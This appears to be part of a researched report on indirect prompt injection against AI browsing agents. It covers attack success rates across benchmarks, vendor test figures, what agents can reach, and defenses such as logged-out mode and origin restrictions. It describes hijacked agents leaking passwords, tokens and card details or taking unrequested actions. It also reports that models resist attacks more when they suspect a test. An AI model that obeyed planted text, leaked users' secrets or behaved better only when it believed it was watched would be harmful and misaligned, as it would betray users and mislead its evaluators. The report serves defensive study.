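A victim may never notice the attack. Sewani points out in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that an agent can carry out planted instructions without any sign that something went wrong. In Zenity's attack on 1Password, for instance, Comet told the user that it had dealt with the meeting. People who asked for a summary and received one have little reason to check what else the agent did.

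Shops have trouble recognising forced purchases too. The order would come from the customer's usual device and account, so if the customer disputed it, the shop might reasonably suspect a mistake or a false claim. A bank that refunded the money would probably record card fraud without learning that an agent was involved.

Stolen passwords are even harder to trace. An attacker may wait months before using one, and by then the victim may also suspect a phishing email, malware or a breach at another company. The agent's history might show how the password was stolen, but only if someone keeps it and thinks to check it. Vendors are best placed to search for hijacked sessions, but publishing their findings could damage their product's reputation.

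The planted text may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages where an instruction had been part of the HTML, and in about a third of cases it was no longer there. Some of the pages were job listings that had closed or forms that had changed, so this is not evidence that attackers were trying to hide what they had done. Instructions sent in a malicious email may never appear on a public page.

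These are reasons why harm could remain hidden, not evidence that it has occurred. Alternatively, there may have been very little harm because criminals have had easier ways to make money. Google points out that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them.

One North Korean campaign shows how much criminals can steal with the older methods. According to Trent, authorities in the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany reported that the attackers had posed as recruiters and tricked job seekers into installing malware. Between December 2025 and July 2026, they compromised at least 30,000 devices and stole about $10.7 million in cryptocurrency. Criminals who can do this have little need to experiment with planted comments. Google expects that to change as agents become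 more capable, and therefore more valuable targets, and as attackers use AI to reduce their costs.

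## How often agents follow planted instructions

Published tests of the obedience condition have found that agents act on planted text anywhere from 0% to nearly 100% of the time.

Much of that spread comes from differences in test design. Researchers choose which models to attack, how much the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. They also decide whether one wrong click counts as a successful attack or whether the agent has to complete the attacker's whole plan.

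### A first wrong step or the whole goal

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both in *WASP*, using working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could post and comment but could not add pop-ups, change the layout or inspect the agent.

The user asked the agent for something simple, such as a comment on a post. The attacker's 21 goals were more serious and included deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the user's account, and creating an access token and sending it to the attacker.

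| Model | Agent started on the attacker's goal | Agent achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 51% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% |

Across all the agents in the study, agents started following the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the agents weren't capable enough to complete the attacks. The model most likely to start on the attacker's goal, o1, was also the most likely to finish, so the low completion rates were not evidence of good judgement. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

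Later papers don't always make clear which of the two figures they mean. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, which is how often agents started on the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also uses the looser measure, but explains that, to be cautious, it counts any run in which planted text diverts the agent from the user's task.

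The more useful measure depends on the harm. If the attacker only wants a click on a link, the agent's first wrong step completes the attack. Stealing an access token takes more steps, and an agent that creates a token but fails to send it to the attacker has leaked nothing.

In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied why agents seldom finish long attacks. In a pilot study with 20 runs per setting, they planted text with instructions to leave the agent's route for either one step or several. Agents completed the longer detour less often, and only 40% of the time in the more complex environment.

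The researchers then designed an attack for long tasks, assuming an attacker who can write on several pages of a site but doesn't know the user's exact request. They tested it on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus in an environment adapted from WASP. In the longest GitLab tasks, where the answer the user wanted was ten steps from the start page, the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 96% of runs and achieved that goal in 67%. Six older attacks succeeded in 0% to 58% of runs.

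The percentages imply only 24 runs per attack, so the 95% confidence interval around 67% is roughly 47% to 82%. The newer attack succeeded 16 times and the best older attack 14 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On shorter GitLab tasks the newer attack's lead was wider, at 58% to 25% in one comparison and 50% to 29% in another.

The new attack was also harder to notice. In 48% of runs, the agent achieved the attacker's goal and then finished the user's task, compared with at most 17% for the older attacks.

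Liu and colleagues simplified the interface for the attacker's goals so that an agent wouldn't seem safe merely because it couldn't operate the site. This removed an obstacle that may have stopped the WASP agents, so the results don't show that agents have become better at completing WASP's attacks. The 67% is closer to a measure of how often the agent would go along with a long attack if it had the skill to complete it.

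### Which model and which attack

A weak agent's low attack success rate can be misleading even when an attack needs only a single click to succeed. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 18 everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. The attacker could edit text that an ordinary user of the site could edit. The researchers tested six models on all 630 combinations of task and attack text, with 35 texts for each task. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button that led to an outside site.

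Agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack. GPT-5 completed 89%, so its low rate is much better evidence that it resisted the instructions.

Like *AdInject*, the benchmark measures nothing after the click, so it doesn't show how often a theft or harmful purchase would follow. It also misses some disruption. In 639 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then used all 35 permitted steps, apparently stuck in a loop.

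Agents follow planted instructions more often when the attacker knows what the user asked for. In TRAP, the success rate rose by up to nearly six times when the planted text referred to the user's task. In the longest GitLab tasks in the WebTrap experiments, one of the older attacks achieved its goal in 14 of 24 runs when the attacker knew the user's exact request, and a version without that knowledge did so in 8.

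Knowing which model the agent uses may matter less. The machine-generated strings of Johnson, Pham and Le failed on other models, but many of TRAP's attacks, which were in readable language, worked on other models too. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models 83% of the time on average. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%, because many were too weak to work on the more resistant models.

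The same agent may follow planted instructions far more often in one kind of attack than in another. *SecureWebArena* (2025) tested nine agents on several kinds of attack, with 30 tasks for each kind. By one of the benchmark's measures, pop-ups worked on GPT-5 in 97% of tasks, deceptive advertisements in 67% and indirect prompt injections in 37%. On UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating screens, the same three attacks worked in 80%, 3% and 20% of tasks.

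Attacks that worked on older models can also fail on newer ones. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) turned TRAP's categories of technique into ten attack templates and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None succeeded. The paper suggests that the newer models had fixed some of the weaknesses TRAP found, but it gives two other possible reasons. Its eight websites consisted mostly of forms, unlike TRAP's, and it did not separately test some of the features that had made TRAP's attacks more effective. It therefore doesn't claim to have refuted TRAP.

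### Instructions taken from real websites

Researchers designed the attacks in these benchmarks to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues instead tested instructions that people had already planted on public websites. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions and gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

Smaller models had the highest compliance rate, 8%, when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the fall to structural cues, which plain text removes. These cues can show the model that a sentence comes from a hidden comment, for example, and is therefore less likely to be the user's.

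Browsing agents that read the accessibility tree also keep much of a page's structure, so the lower figures may be more relevant to them. But the models in this experiment were only summarising, with no browser, no signed-in session and nothing to click. Much of the planted text also consisted of stock phrases that model developers have had years to learn about. The result is good evidence that much of the planted text now on public websites has little effect on a summary, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to an agent.

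### What developers report

Developers can test their own products with attacks that outsiders don't have. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its Claude extension for Chrome against an automated attacker that changed its approach instead of repeating a fixed text. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with the safeguards Anthropic was then introducing. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

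A month later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more elaborate attacker, a language model OpenAI had trained to hijack Atlas's agent. This model could first test an attack on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage no outsider has. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the hijacked agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

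Some of these attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps. WASP had found that agents started more attacks than they finished, but these long attacks meant that this gap was no longer reliable protection by the end of 2025. OpenAI trained an updated agent to resist the new attacks but gave no success rate for either version, so its post shows that long attacks could work but not how often they did. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

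Anthropic has since published more figures, many of them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One of its tests covers 129 browser environments and allows several attempts in each. VentureBeat's account of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, reports that when the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

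The same test shows that a 0% result can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all ten templates based on TRAP, but in this test it followed planted instructions in 50.7% of attempts without safeguards. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the attacks and the set-up.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, the next model in the series. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's largest gains in this area of safety were in resisting prompt injection, in browsers and elsewhere.

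Anthropic gave further results in 2026, when it made the extension available to all paying customers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic said the test had become too easy, so it switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who break into systems to test them.

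| Anthropic's test | Design | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment; share of encountered attacks that worked | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| May 2026 system card | Several attempts in each of 129 browser environments; share of attempts that worked | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 4.8: 0.5% |
| General release of Claude in Chrome, 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers; share that worked among those reaching the model | Opus 4.5: 17.6%; Opus 5: 3.8% | Opus 4.5: 16.7%, with safeguards from November 2025; Opus 5: 0%, with the newer ones |

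Rates in different rows can't be compared because the attacks were different, so Opus 4.8's 31.5% doesn't mean it is worse than Opus 4.5 at 8.0%. Both models in the last row faced the same evaluation, and the newer one did far better.

The Opus 4.5 results also show that a safeguard can quickly lose its value. In the November 2025 test, the new safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that succeeded without them. Against the red-teamers' stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that month lowered the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target" and trains its models and filters on a growing library of known attacks, so the newer safeguards may look better against those attacks than against future ones.

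If a test finds no successful attacks in n independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are typical of what the agent will face.

Outside researchers can still find attacks that work, as Zenity's August 2026 hijacking of Claude in Chrome showed. Zenity may have attacked an earlier version of Claude or used a technique missing from Anthropic's tests. Attackers can therefore get agents in use in 2026 to follow planted instructions, but they probably need something better than a well-known trick against the best-defended ones.

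Other developers' figures are less specific to browsing. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only in a test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and external content, which is how a web page reaches a browsing agent.

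Independent test results aren't always comparable across models either. The security company Gray Swan runs an automated attacker called Shade, which developers use to test their models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants and replayed each on the Beam model from the point where planted text could appear. The report warns against comparing the result across models, partly because Shade had trained on Claude models. Shade may have learned weaknesses particular to Claude, so another model could look safer only because Shade hadn't trained on it.

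### One attempt or many

Attackers can usually try more than once, for example by posting several comments on a page. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against repeated attempts, using what it considered very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse in the same benchmark, where attack success rates reached 92%.

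How often an agent follows planted instructions also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, at least one of 200 still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

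A low success rate per exposure adds up just as a low risk per task does. An exposure here means one occasion on which an agent reads an attack. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts to hijack an agent aren't independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some combinations of attack and task are much harder than others, and an attack that fails in a hard case is likely to fail there again.

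Suppose that one planted text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An agent that reads 100 texts, each drawn at random, has a 63% chance of obeying at least one. An agent that reads the same randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1% chance, because it either always obeys that text or never does. The average success rate per exposure is 1% in both cases. When the success rate varies between attacks but stays constant for each one, repeating a single randomly chosen attack never gives a higher chance of at least one success than the formula does.

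Adaptive attackers can do better than this. If they learn from each attempt, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Developers counter this by training their models on attacks they discover.

Dependence also affects how harm is spread across users. If 100 people's agents read the same comment and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But in the extreme case above, usually none of the agents would obey, and occasionally all 100 would. A product with many users could therefore go a long time without an incident and then have many at once.

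These calculations all assume that the agent is already reading an attack, but most pages don't contain one. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 of the archive's pages at random would have roughly a 1 in 1,240 chance of encountering a planted instruction. If it obeyed 1% of the time, the chance of a hijacking over the 100 pages would be about 1 in 124,000, compared with 63% if every page contained an attack.

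Even that figure is probably too high for theft on the open web, since very little of the planted text was meant to steal anything. But it is far too low for someone an attacker has singled out. An attacker who sends 100 emails to a person whose agent reads the inbox doesn't have to wait for the agent to come across planted text. In that case, 63% is a more sensible starting point, though still not a forecast.

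### Whether models behave better when they suspect a test

Applying any laboratory rate to ordinary use assumes that agents would behave the same way in both. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues examined this assumption with six leading models and four published benchmarks, including WASP and DoomArena. They collected 4,608 trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did during a task.

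When asked what each trajectory was for, the models classified more than half of those from every benchmark as evaluations. In three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted. The unprompted remarks are more convincing, since a direct question can suggest its own answer. It would also help to know how often the same models mistake genuine browsing sessions for tests.

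Li and colleagues then tested whether this suspicion changes behaviour. When they added a cue to DoomArena telling the model that it was being evaluated, the attack success rate fell by 10.9 percentage points, a large drop given that the six models' usual rate on the benchmark was 22.3%. A cue of the same length about something else had no such effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

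The researchers also built a more realistic benchmark of 50 tasks. Its attack success rate was 80.7%, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP for the same six models. Some of the gap may come from better attacks rather than realism, because the new benchmark was also adaptive and designed to be difficult.

The experiment with the cue isolates the effect of suspicion more cleanly, but it only made models more suspicious than they already were, so it doesn't show how they would behave with no suspicion at all. If removing suspicion makes models obey planted text more often, agents in everyday use obey it more often than benchmark results suggest, by an amount nobody has measured.

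## What the agent can reach: passwords, signed-in accounts and other sites

An agent that obeys planted text can use only the passwords, accounts and sites it can reach. If the pizzeria's customer has never signed in to a bank in that browser and hasn't told the agent any passwords, a planted review might get the agent to order the wrong pizza, but it can't get the agent into the bank account. What the agent can reach depends partly on the product and partly on where the user has signed in, often long before the attack.

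### Four kinds of access

An agent may see a password if the user types it into the request or if the agent opens a page or file that contains it. A hijacked agent can then send the password to any site it can type into, and the attacker can use it later from another computer.

In other set-ups, a password manager or another program outside the model enters the password into the login form and reports to the model only that the sign-in worked. The agent never sees the password, so it can't pass it on, but it still gains access to the account.

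Many agents need no password because they inherit the user's signed-in browser session. They can read anything the account displays and press any button it offers. Those pages usually don't show the password, but they may show other secrets, such as the sign-in code that Comet found in Gmail during Brave's demonstration.

An agent can also start in a session with none of the user's cookies, so it isn't signed in to the user's accounts on the websites it visits.

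| Agent's access | Credentials a hijacked agent could leak | Forced clicks that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the password | The password, and any secret in the account it opens | Any the account allows, once the agent signs in |
| Has the password filled in | Any secret the account displays, and the password too if the filling goes wrong | Any the account allows without a further check |
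| Inherits a signed-in session | Any secret the account displays, but usually not the password | Any the account allows without a further check |
| Starts signed out | Only secrets in the user's request or the agent's history | Clicks on advertisements, downloads and other actions that need no account |

An agent that starts signed out gains access to an account if the user signs in for it during the task. An agent that inherits the user's signed-in accounts can also see passwords if one of those accounts is a password manager, as in Zenity's attack on 1Password.

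### What seven agentic browsers could read and do

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what the agents in seven browsers could reach. They put harmless facts about a fictional user on websites they had built, then asked each agent questions whose answers showed which parts of a page it had read. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without the mode that lets its agent act by itself.

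| Product, January–February 2026 | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if signed in | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | Only after permission to switch modes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
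| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in its new Auto Browse mode |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A frame is a part of a web page that shows content from elsewhere, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Under the same-origin policy, a page and a frame from another site can't read each other's content, but an agent that reads both can carry information between them.

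Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed one such theft, on Atlas in agent mode. The user asks for a summary of a page, and the agent reads the page and its frame, then enters what it read into a form that sends the data to the attacker. The attack worked both when the page was hostile and when the frame was. A hostile frame is more worrying, because a malicious advertisement could take the contents of the mailbox page around it. Stealing from a bank site framed in a hostile page is harder, since sites with sensitive content often block other sites from framing them, and browsers restrict the cookies that framed sites receive.

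OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to develop sophisticated injections, and their basic test of whether the agent would obey a page amounted to asking it to do what the page said. The theft is therefore strong evidence that Atlas could access data on one site and pass it to another, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger's text could make it do so.

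Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft because they could read frames from other sites and type into pages, but none of the three followed the injected instructions in the basic test. If a better injection worked, the researchers write, all four agents could also submit forms on other sites as the user, which would be a forced click.

The "no" entries in the table also need care, because the tests recorded what an agent did, not what it could do. Firefox's agent could not have read a frame, since the browser sent it only the text of the outer page, in a prompt the user could see. Atlas may have been able to read frames in its ordinary mode. In early experiments, it sometimes included a frame's content in its summaries, but it later stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model was declining to use the content. If so, an attacker might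 be able to get the model to use it.

Claude in Chrome had the widest reach of the seven. It is an extension with permission to access every site, and it could run its own code inside pages, which none of the others did. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned users against it on a website about the research, last updated in April 2026. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence that its models resist planted instructions, but a rare failure could do more damage in Claude in Chrome than in a product with less access.

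### Limits on sites, and how quickly products change

Some vendors restrict which sites an agent may enter. Google describes a mechanism meant to confine Gemini's agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Such a limit would also do little when the task involves two sites. If a user asks the agent to order a pizza with a discount code from their email, both the pizza site and the mailbox are related to the task.

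Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. This keeps a hijacked agent out of a signed-in bank session, but not out of a mailbox it is allowed to read. Comet lets the user decide which sites to block.

Descriptions of these products go out of date quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages in late January, during Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, which changed one of their results. They found that Copilot in Edge could not act on pages at all, but Zenity hijacked it and four other products at Black Hat in August. Microsoft may have added capabilities between the two tests, or the attack may have used capabilities that the earlier tests missed. Callahan, who covered the demonstration for Forkast, reports that some of the vendors declined to patch their products.

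### Secrets the agent remembers

A browsing agent may also have access to what it read in earlier tasks. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals their fictional user liked. It listed seven, drawing on past conversations and pages from earlier tests. Atlas and Gemini also carried chat history from one tab to another, though not always consistently.

The facts in this test were harmless, and the researchers didn't try to retrieve a password this way. But a secret that an agent read last week could in principle still be available when the agent visits a hostile page today, even if the user has since signed out of the site the secret came from, because signing out doesn't remove anything from the agent's memory.

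An agent's memory can also help an attacker by obscuring where a statement came from. An agent might recognise a bank page as fake during one visit, then repeat the page's phone number weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. In a University of Washington news article about the study, Roesner says some agents mixed information from different sources, probably because they were revising and compressing their memory.

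### Every account the browser remembers

An agent may be able to reach accounts that the user doesn't have open. In January 2026, Trail of Bits reported that agentic browsers automatically attach the user's cookies to requests the agent makes. A hijacked agent can therefore open a site the user last visited a month ago and already be signed in. How many accounts it can reach this way depends on how many sessions the browser still holds, which most people don't know.

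Trail of Bits used this to get an agent to fetch data from one site and leak it to another party. In the published example, the data was only the name in a site's greeting to its signed-in user, but the same access would have exposed anything else the site displayed. In another attack, when the user asked for a summary, a direct message on Instagram led the agent to reveal contacts' names or snippets of messages.

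Trail of Bits does not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so readers can't check whether a particular browser has since improved. The consultancy also says the model's training and guardrails did little to stop the attacks. Restricting the sites an agent could contact did not reliably prevent leaks, because data could leave by indirect routes.

One attack signed the user in to the attacker's account. A user who didn't notice might then enter private information there. The user's credentials don't leave the browser, at least at first. The attack works because the agent can change the browser's sessions as well as use them.

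The simplest remedy that Trail of Bits recommends is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with no access to the user's cookies, history or storage. The agent then can't do anything in the user's accounts, which is much of what people want it for. A product could restore some of that ability by having the user sign in again in the separate browser whenever a task requires it.

The consultancy also proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. Let *O* be the set of origins whose content has entered the chat. The agent may then send requests to

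- any origin, if *O* is empty;
- only the origin in *O*, if there is exactly one;
- no origin, if there are two or more.

The last rule exists because nobody can tell which of several sources influenced the model's output. Under these rules, an agent that had read the user's mailbox could not carry anything to an attacker's site, but it also couldn't open the pizzeria's site to use the discount code it had just found. The proposal would stop most of the cross-site theft described here, but as it stands it would also rule out many of the tasks that vendors advertise.

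In June 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the same problem and proposed a less drastic version, SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with the origin it came from and interrupts only when the agent is about to write that data to a different origin. The user can then approve the transfer, so the protection depends on users reading what they approve. In their tests, SOPGuard blocked every such transfer the user hadn't approved and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%.

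### Starting signed out

When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described a "logged out mode" in which the agent acts without access to the user's credentials (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that doesn't require the user's accounts. He thought the logged-in mode most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, which is generally safer than telling the agent to review emails and do whatever they require.

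Willison called the logged-out mode "very smart" and uses a similar arrangement when programming. In this mode the agent has no signed-in session for an attacker to misuse, so the protection doesn't depend on how well the model recognises planted text. Stealing a code from a mailbox and approving an outside application both require a signed-in account, so neither attack would work.

The advice about trusted sites is less helpful, because a trustworthy company may run a site full of text from strangers. Zenity's later attack on Atlas began with a comment posted on X and went on to the user's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts. Trail of Bits makes the same point about Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia, which all show visitors what other people have posted.

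Willison also objected that the logged-in mode leaves a security decision to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the logged-in setting persisted in Atlas, which added to that burden. Someone who turned it on to reorder groceries could still have it on the next day, when asking for a summary of an unfamiliar page.

A signed-out agent can still click advertisements, download files and repeat false claims to the user. It can also reveal anything in its instructions, so logged-out mode would have done little against LoginTrap.

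### Filling in a password without showing it to the agent

A user may want an agent to sign in somewhere without knowing the password. Password managers already fill in forms for people, and they normally offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it. This check helps an agent the same way it helps a person. A password manager that compared addresses would have had no password to offer on LoginTrap's fake login pages.

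For the separation to work, the password has to go into the form without passing through the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind, from tests of agents against attacks in simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. On one simulated site, an autofill tool gave the user's saved card details to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, and the agent emailed them to someone else. If the tool had put the details directly into the payment form and returned only a confirmation, the agent would have had no card number to send.

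The attacker in that case had planted the instructions in the agent's tools, not on a web page. Chen and colleagues found that instructions in tools and add-on skills consistently succeeded more often than those in the agent's environment, such as emails and pages. They also found agents harder to attack on payment, shopping and travel sites than on communication services. The case therefore illustrates a badly designed autofill tool well, but it doesn't show how often a planted comment could cause the same theft.

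Even if a tool fills in a password and returns nothing to the model, the password may not stay secret. A login form displays the password as dots, but the text is still in the DOM, where an agent with enough access can read it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude in Chrome and Atlas's signed-in agent both read the text in a masked field. The researchers had typed that text by hand, but a password manager fills the same kind of field, so an agent that can read masked fields may see the password once it has been filled in.

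Comet did not read masked fields in those tests and would not type passwords for the user. These restrictions would have kept the agent from copying a password out of a login form, but they did not prevent the 1Password takeover, because the extension filled in the password.

A well-designed filling tool therefore protects the password but not the account. After signing in, the agent has the same powers as one that started in a signed-in browser. Keeping the password secret still helps, because the attacker can't use it later or try it on other sites where the user has reused it.

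### Meta Muse: credentials outside the agent's area

Meta designed its personal agent, Muse, to never hold real credentials. Muse, which launched on 8 September 2026, has its own browser, works through accounts the user connects and can make purchases. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta assumed the agent might be attacked and divided the virtual machine into two areas. The agent, its files and its tools run in one, a closed-off container that handles untrusted content, and the software that stores credentials runs in the other. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), the agent uses surrogate tokens in place of real passwords and payment details.

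A separate program called Sentinel controls Muse's traffic to the outside world. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta (2026) promised at launch that nothing Muse did would reach the internet without Sentinel's approval.

On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published an attack that began when Muse opened a malicious web page. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the page could alter the user's private conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server without any approval prompt. The researchers also exploited other software flaws to take full control of the virtual machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel. They did not reach other users' machines or the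 host server.

According to KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a German account, the attack started with a flaw in the Chromium browser that Muse used for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. The flaw let the page run code inside the agent's container. Sentinel then misclassified certain outgoing requests and let the conversations through. To reach the credentials from the container, the researchers also needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the machine's operating system.

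The Hacker News mentions the browser flaw only in connection with the full takeover, so the published accounts leave some doubt about how the conversations got out. If KIberblick is right, the attacker compromised the software around the model without planting any instruction, and Muse was not a hijacked agent in the sense used here. The obedience condition and training the model to resist injections would then have been irrelevant.

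Trail of Bits had warned in January that attackers could combine planted text with an ordinary browser flaw. Many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so the text could lead the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed flaw.

Separating the credentials gave them some protection. The attacker first got the user's conversations, which were accessible from the agent's area, and needed an additional flaw to get the credentials. Such a flaw is harder to find than a model that can be tricked. But people tell an assistant a great deal, possibly including passwords, and a design that protects only the credential store leaves what they say exposed.

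NebuSec says that each of Muse's controls worked as designed and that the attack still succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with KIberblick's report that Sentinel misjudged some requests, unless the design was at fault. KIberblick also points out that the credential store, Sentinel and the agent's container shared one machine and one kernel, so a single flaw there exposed all three. A checkpoint on a separate machine would have been harder to bypass.

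The work was a laboratory demonstration. NebuSec says Meta's team fixed every weakness before publication, though The Hacker News notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed this.

*Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation made public on 21 September. Malware already running on the Mac could capture the token used to control the agent. Wardle showed that a compromised session could then find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day. The attack required malware, not a web page, but it shows that stealing access to the agent could give an attacker as much as stealing the logins to every account connected to it.

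### Secrets that researchers hand to the agent

In many laboratory studies, none of these barriers exist because the researchers put the secret in the agent's instructions. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for often testing whether a page can extract sensitive information from the user's own prompt. LoginTrap's average success rate of 86% comes from this kind of set-up.

How realistic it is for a user to give an agent sensitive details depends on the task. In a case study from *What It Is, Not What It Says*, the user asks the agent to pay for the items in a basket and gives it the card number, expiry date and security code, as someone might well do. The payment provider was entitled to the card details, but it had added a hidden field for the basket's contents, and an unprotected agent filled that in too.

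Passwords are less likely to appear in a request. Suppose users include one in 1 of every 100 requests that lead to a fake login page, and the agent has no other way to get it. An agent that gives up the password 86% of the time when it has one would then do so in less than 1% of all such requests (0.86 × 0.01). The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, but any realistic value would bring the laboratory rate down considerably.

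The same reduction doesn't apply to attacks that use a signed-in session. Many people stay signed in to their email for months, so an agent that inherits the browser's sessions will often have the access an attacker needs, even if the user has told it nothing. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, SOPBench, is closer to this situation. The user first gives the agent an ordinary task involving private information on one site, which leaves that information in the agent's history. The user then gives it an unrelated task on another site, where the attacker has planted text. All five agentic browsers in the study moved data between sites when they shouldn't have, sometimes without any attack, although most of the web pages were synthetic.

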